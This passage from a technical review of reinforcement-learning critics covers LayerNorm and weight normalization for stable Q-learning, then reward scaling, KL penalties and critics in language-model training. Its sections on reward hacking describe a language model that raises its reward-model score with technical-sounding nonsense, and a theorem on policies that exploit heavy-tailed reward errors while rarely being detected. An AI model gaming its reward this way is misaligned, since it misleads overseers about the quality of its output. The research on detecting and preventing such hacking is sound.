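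LayerNorm alone therefore leaves a possible source of growth, but it is small enough that an L2 penalty, which pulls the last layer's weights slightly towards zero, can cancel it. The other unstable terms come from the lower layers and the network's nonlinearity, and they shrink as the network gets wider. Gallici and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently wide network with LayerNorm and a suitable L2 penalty converges without a target network, even with off-policy data.

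The theorem doesn't give the network width it requires. It also assumes a decaying learning rate, weights that stay within a bounded region, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Convergence means the average update becomes zero, but the values at that point may still be inaccurate. A strong L2 penalty would guarantee stability without LayerNorm, but only by pulling all the values towards zero.

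Gallici and colleagues stopped the divergence in Baird's example by combining LayerNorm with a small L2 penalty, and most of the effect came from LayerNorm. They did not need the penalty in any of their other experiments.

### Q-learning without a target network

Gallici and colleagues used these results to design PQN, a version of DQN without a target network or a large replay buffer. It plays many copies of a game at once and trains on the latest steps from all of them. On ten representative Atari games, it scored higher than PPO and trained in 1 hour per game instead of 2.5. After another 100 million frames (30 more minutes), it matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complicated successor of DQN that takes about 3 days per game. Removing LayerNorm clearly lowered PQN's scores.

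PQN does not test heavily reused data. It made about 780,000 gradient updates in 200 million frames, compared with 12.5 million for older methods, and it trained on data from a policy close to the current one. Fresh data and few updates both make divergence less likely. PQN also combined rewards from several steps before using a value estimate, which weakens bootstrapping. This performed much better than one-step targets.

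Yue and colleagues tested soft actor-critic, which uses a replay buffer, on two simulated robots. Without its slowly updated target network, the agent scored close to zero. With LayerNorm added and still no target network, it performed as well as the standard version.

### Stability at a cost in return

Bu and colleagues tested LayerNorm on Walker2d with 4 updates per step. They trained 32 pairs of wide critics, one with LayerNorm and one without, using the same seed for both. The script stopped 17 of the 32 plain critics and none of the LayerNorm critics, which is strong evidence that LayerNorm prevents this failure.

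The LayerNorm agents learned less, though. In the 15 pairs where neither run failed, their median return near the end was 84.8, compared with 251.7 for the plain critics. This comparison excludes the plain runs that failed, but in the main Walker2d experiment the failing runs had reached returns about as high as those of the surviving runs. The gap might disappear in longer training, since a plain critic can still diverge later, but the experiment covered only one task and its 80,000 steps were too few to show this.

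LayerNorm slowed the growth of the Q-values but did not stop it. Over the 10,000-step early window, the median growth rates correspond to a 16-fold increase with LayerNorm and 40-fold without it. Some of this growth is legitimate, because the estimates start close to zero.

### Normalizing the weights as well

LayerNorm limits a layer's outputs but not its weights. If a layer's weights double, the normalization that follows cancels the change, but an update of the same size has half as much effect on what the layer computes. As weights grow at different speeds, some layers almost stop learning while others change too fast.

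*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the SimbaV2 architecture. SimbaV2 keeps each layer's features at length 1, as Hussing and colleagues did for the last hidden layer, and rescales the weight vectors to length 1 after every update. Separate learned scaling factors let the network adjust the strength of each feature. The critic is categorical, with a fixed range of values, and the agent divides its rewards by the running standard deviation of the return.

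Dividing by the standard deviation alone can fail when an agent becomes consistently good. If every return is close to 1,000, the standard deviation is small, and the scaled returns may exceed the critic's range. SimbaV2 therefore also tracks the largest return so far and divides by a larger number when needed to keep the scaled returns within that range.

Lee and colleagues combined SimbaV2 with soft actor-critic on 57 simulated control tasks. These are the average normalized scores after a million steps, without resets:

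| Updates per step | SimbaV2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.848 |
| 2 | 0.892 |
| 8 | 0.911 |

SimbaV2's gain from 2 to 8 updates per step is smaller than the uncertainty in its scores, but the extra updates did no apparent harm. The earlier Simba, which used LayerNorm, stopped improving at 1 or 2 updates per step on the hardest tasks unless it was reset periodically. Resets slightly reduced SimbaV2's performance.

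A version with the categorical critic and reward scaling but without the new normalization did not benefit from more updates, so the normalization was essential for that benefit. At 2 updates per step, replacing the categorical critic with a squared-error critic lowered the average to 0.846, and removing reward scaling lowered it to 0.852. SimbaV2 kept the sizes of features, weights and gradients much steadier than Simba did. The researchers did not measure how often value estimates diverged, so the better scores could also come from faster learning in a critic that was already stable.

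### A new critic for an existing policy

Robot researchers increasingly start with a policy that has learned from human demonstrations and then improve it with RL. In residual RL, the original policy stays frozen and a small network learns a correction:

action = base action + λ × correction

where λ is often about 0.1. The policy is competent from the beginning, but the critic knows nothing about it.

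Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the critic's estimates with the returns that the base policy actually earned. Without initial data, the error fell briefly and then diverged. When the replay buffer started with steps from the base policy, the error dropped quickly and stayed low. On the hardest task, inserting a peg into a hole, the agent failed completely without this data. They used 20,000 initial steps in later experiments. Adding random exploration to these steps did not help, so covering the region where the policy would act mattered more than variety.

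Training the critic on this data before the correction started learning did not help and often made things worse. Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for random actions to its targets. At the start, the correction is almost deterministic, so the bonus becomes a penalty many times larger than the task reward, and the value estimates become extremely negative. Removing the bonus during this phase prevented this, but the critic had to switch to a different target when normal training began, and the early training still gave no real advantage.

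LayerNorm and SimbaV2's normalization both made learning much faster, by about the same amount. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the critic becoming more sensitive to the correction, which has little to do with runaway values. The base action is much larger than the correction, so an ordinary critic's estimates barely change with the correction. Normalization made the estimates several times more responsive to it, so the actor could learn which corrections were useful. An improvement after adding LayerNorm therefore does not by itself show that the original critic was diverging.

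## Reward scale and critics in language-model training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that researchers commonly set γ to 1 because answers have finite length. The ceiling of r_max/(1 − γ) then no longer applies, so the size of the return depends on the reward.

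### Verdicts and scores

In mathematics and programming, a checker can give a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. If this is the only reward, every return is 0 or 1. The true value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will complete it correctly, so it can't exceed 1 even if the answer runs to 10,000 tokens. With a reward of 1 per token, the value could reach 10,000.

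Most requests have no checker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and researchers train a reward model to give each answer a score r. The scores are usually fitted so that

probability of preferring A to B = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted preference for it is 88%, and a 5-point gap raises this to 99.3%. The formula that converts score gaps into preferences doesn't limit the scores themselves. *VAPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, gives −4 to 4 as an example range, but training a policy to maximize the score pushes it toward answers that score outside the usual range.

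RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. For each token, the penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the token's new probability to its original one. The average of this log ratio over the new model's own answers is the KL divergence. When trainers subtract the penalty from the reward, it becomes part of the return, so the return is no longer limited to 1 even if a checker's verdict is.

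### Rewards that level off

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on raw scores. The scores kept rising, but another language model used as a judge increasingly preferred the answers Gemma had given before RL. This is called reward hacking. When asked for slides on chip design, one trained model produced technical-sounding nonsense.

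Fu and colleagues propose that the reward should be bounded and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. They justify the bound by arguing that large rewards make returns vary more, which makes the critic's squared error harder to reduce. The critic's errors then distort the advantage, which is roughly the return minus the critic's prediction. PPO uses the advantage to set how much to raise or lower each token's probability.

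The paper proves that if every reward is smaller than 1 in size, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². Its experiments use a γ of 0.999, which makes this bound a million, too loose to explain much. Ignoring the KL penalty allows a simpler and better bound based on the range of a single reward. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, while a score between −4 and 4 can have a variance of up to 16.

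Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the reward

σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the original model's answer to the same prompt. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer. Going from level with the original answer to 1 point above it raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but going from 4 points above to 5 adds only 0.01. Fu and colleagues found that these probabilities matched the judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, after which a higher score was a poor guide to quality.

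They compared several ways of transforming the score. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before RL, after one pass through the data and with an adjustment for length:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Normalized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
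| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Running normalization doesn't change which answers score highest, so its failure to prevent hacking is unsurprising. The clipping limits rise along with the average score, which may be why clipping failed too. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum, which also bounds the reward, did nearly as well as PAR at first, but its win rate fell during a second pass while PAR's held up. A fixed ceiling on the raw score and a stronger KL penalty also reduced hacking.

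Further experiments with four base models help separate reward hacking from problems with the critic. When Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B were trained with PPO on raw scores, they first hacked the reward, and then their scores and win rates both collapsed. PAR prevented this. GRPO, which has no critic, never collapsed but didn't prevent hacking. On Llama, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the scores kept rising, and PAR only reduced the drop. The flawed reward therefore seems to cause the hacking, and the critic probably contributes to the collapse. Qwen3-4B, from a third model family, showed neither hacking nor collapse under PPO. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint in a run. It mainly makes good performance last longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

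### When a KL penalty is not enough

A KL penalty leaves the score unbounded and limits how far the policy can move. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. They call errors heavy-tailed if the probability of an error exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), which is a weaker condition than infinite variance.

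They prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. One such policy raises the probability of exceeding a very high reward t to c/t. Answers with rewards above t then contribute at least c to the average reward.

Take c = 10, and suppose the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed one:

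| t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by at least 10 in every case. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence from the original policy falls towards zero as t increases, because the new policy so rarely behaves differently. With the light tail, the divergence stays near 10, because the original policy was extremely unlikely to give the extreme answers.

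Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as true quality plus an error. If the true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence has almost the same average quality as the original model. The reward can therefore increase without limit while the answers get no better. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that such a policy would also be hard to detect, because it matches the original model nearly all the time. In the second row of the table, only one answer in 100,000 exceeds t.

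The theorem shows that these policies exist but does not show that training finds them. An algorithm that learns from its own samples is unlikely to discover an answer with an original probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true quality might also improve.

Light-tailed errors are safer only if they are independent of true quality. In that case, if quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Without independence, quality can fail to keep growing. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model makes errors only on answers whose quality is within 1 of the average. If those errors have a standard deviation of 2, an answer with a score of 6 is much more likely to be an ordinary answer with a large error than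 an excellent one. Selecting for ever higher scores then returns the average quality to its original level.

Bounding the reward rules out the failure in the theorem but can cause others. For example, trading profits are heavy-tailed, so clipping them would remove the agent's incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the limits. The truncated means used for noisy rewards wouldn't be a reliable fix either, because their threshold keeps rising and a reward model repeats the same error each time it scores the same answer.

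### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous.

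Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's answers. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The gains in the theorem require far less KL divergence, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

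Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also say that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the theory, they made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to a power and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on these rewards and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality.

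With a KL penalty and heavy tails, the stand-in score rose and then collapsed while the training reward generally kept increasing. With Rényi penalties, which punish large changes in probability more severely, the score rose and leveled off. These penalties could help because, in the example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence of the heavy-tailed policy rises from 11.5 at t = 1,000 to 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, so the penalty grows instead of shrinking as the policy moves further into the tail.

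Part of the Rényi penalties' benefit could come from a stronger penalty overall. Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty a weight of 1, and for any given policy the Rényi divergences they used are at least as large as the KL divergence. They saw a similar pattern when the policy exploited flaws in an unmodified reward model, so heavy tails may also emerge during training.

### Normalizing rewards without a critic

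GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, avoids learning values altogether. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the answer gets this advantage. Adding 1,000 to all the rewards, or multiplying them by 1,000, doesn't change the advantages, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A single huge reward also has a limited effect. If seven of eight answers get 0 and one gets a positive reward, their advantages are −0.38 and 2.65, whether the positive reward is 1 or a million. With n answers, no advantage can exceed √(n − 1), the same kind of limit Pop-Art places on its targets.

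The objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that it changes how much each prompt counts. With 0-or-1 rewards and a success rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for a prompt the model gets right half the time and about 0.1 for one it gets right 1% of the time. The division therefore raises the harder prompt's weight about fivefold relative to the easier one's. With large groups, the algorithm maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p) across prompts instead of the average success rate.

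The model has little left to learn from prompts with a 99% success rate, yet they get the same extra weight as hard prompts, for which it might be useful. Small groups limit this effect. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain only wrong answers, so all their advantages are zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise in learned scores. Scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 produce the same advantages as scores of 0, 1 and 2, even if the differences among the first three are within the reward model's error. DreamerV3 avoids this problem by never dividing by a range smaller than 1.

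One alternative is to subtract an average without rescaling. Fu and colleagues describe a 2024 method that compares each reward with the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt. This doesn't change the weight of each prompt, but large rewards again produce large updates. Normalizing advantages over a whole batch, which is common in PPO, is a compromise. All prompts share one standard deviation, so their relative weights stay the same, but one extreme reward can shrink every other advantage in the batch.

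DAPO, a later critic-free method, gives every token in the batch equal weight in the loss. As *VAPO* explains, earlier implementations averaged the loss within each answer and then across answers. A token in a 10,000-token answer therefore counted a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer, and training did too little to correct bad long answers.

### Why PPO failed on long answers

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it doesn't separate the good parts from the bad. A critic could, but Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that standard PPO, which uses a critic, failed when models had to reason at length. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell.

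They traced the failure to two errors in the critic. PPO calculates each advantage as a weighted sum of the TD errors from that token onward. When γ = 1, the error l tokens ahead has weight λˡ. At λ = 1, the sum equals the final return minus the critic's prediction. Smaller values of λ make the advantage less noisy but more dependent on the critic, and the usual choice is 0.95.

The first error came from starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers, so it tends to give low scores to unfinished ones, and the critic's predictions rise as the answer gets longer. Each rise makes the latest token look better than expected. If predictions rise by 0.001 per token, this adds about 0.02 to the advantage of an early token but only 0.008 to that of a token ten places before the end. The model therefore learns to favor early tokens, which shortens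 its answers.

The second error came from λ. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.006 in the target for a token 100 steps earlier, and about 5 × 10⁻²³ for one 1,000 steps earlier. The critic therefore learns its early predictions almost entirely from its later ones, so it takes a long time to correct its initial bias.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on actual returns from a fixed policy, then used λ = 1 for the critic and kept 0.95 for the actor. The AIME score rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* added a λ for the actor that depends on answer length l:

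λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

where α is a constant. In long answers, the weight of the final reward at the first token is then about e^(−1/α) regardless of length, instead of vanishing as answers grow. Combined with several other changes, this brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 60.4 on AIME 2024, about 10 points above DAPO, with no crashes in repeated runs.

### A categorical critic for 0-or-1 rewards

*Start Classifying* (August 2026) replaced PPO's squared-error critic with an HL-Gauss critic, which learns probabilities over a fixed range of values. With 0-or-1 rewards, that range is known in advance. The study used 101 bins from −0.1 to 1.1, leaving a margin at each end to avoid truncation bias.

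The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem:

| Critic | Average score | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| Two outcomes, right or wrong | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| One-hot targets | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| Two-hot targets | 17.55% | 45.00% |
| HL-Gauss | 18.74% | 48.06% |

The one-hot critic had as many outputs as the HL-Gauss critic but a lower average score than the squared-error critic, so a larger output layer can't explain the gain. The two-outcome critic, which directly predicted the probability of success, helped the model solve more problems at least once but didn't raise its average score, so classification alone was not enough either. Wider smoothing also reduced the benefit. The average score was only 16.48% with a standard deviation of two bin widths instead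 of 0.75.

HL-Gauss raised the score by 5.2 percentage points on AIME 2025 but by 0.9 on AIME 2024, and each set has only 30 problems. It also raised the average for Qwen3-4B from 15.33% to 17.18% and helped on tasks that involved running code or searching for information. All the models were Qwen models with at most about 7 billion parameters.

To explain the gains, *Start Classifying* compares the advantages of right and wrong answers. On AIME 2024, right answers had an average advantage of 0.227 with the squared-error critic and wrong ones −0.597, so the ratio of wrong to right in magnitude was 2.63. With HL-Gauss it was 1.02. A calibrated critic's advantages average zero over all answers, so the ideal ratio depends on the share of answers that are right. It is 1, which the paper treats as ideal, only if half are right, and would be 0.5 if a third were right.

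The paper also argues that normalizing advantages over the batch doesn't remove the imbalance, but this holds only for errors that differ between states, which are the ones that could mislead the actor. Subtracting the batch average does remove an error shared by all states. If half the answers are right, for example, it turns 0.227 and −0.597 into 0.412 and −0.412.

A direct test of calibration is more convincing. The researchers took 7,680 partial answers and had the model finish each one 256 times to estimate its true chance of success. HL-Gauss reduced the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities by 19.4% compared with the squared-error critic. The difference was largest where success was possible but less likely than not. There, the error was 0.121 for HL-Gauss and 0.296 for the squared-error critic, which was overconfident and so gave the model too little credit for rescuing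 an unpromising answer. Even with HL-Gauss, when the researchers grouped similar predictions, the worst group was wrong by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 42 for squared error.

### Miscalibration without divergence

The improvement from HL-Gauss can't have come from stopping a bootstrapping loop, because the experiments used γ = 1 and λ = 1. With these settings, each critic target was the reward the answer received and contained no value estimate. A critic can therefore be badly miscalibrated even when its targets are exact returns.

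The PPO failure on long answers involved bootstrapping, since at λ = 0.95 most of the critic's targets came from its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues found biased values that were slow to correct, rather than values that grew without limit, and the policy had already begun to shorten its answers.

The collapses that Fu and colleagues observed are harder to classify. Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero under PPO with raw scores, and the same happened with A2C, which also has a critic. They infer that PPO's critic was unstable from its loss, but that loss can rise simply because the returns vary more. Comparing the critic's predictions with the collected returns would help classify the collapses.

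Common practice also removes some of the conditions for divergence. PPO and GRPO mostly train on answers from a recent version of the policy, and neither takes a maximum over estimated values for the next token. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all methods for language models learn from complete returns, and bootstrapping and off-policy actor-critic training remain largely unexplored.
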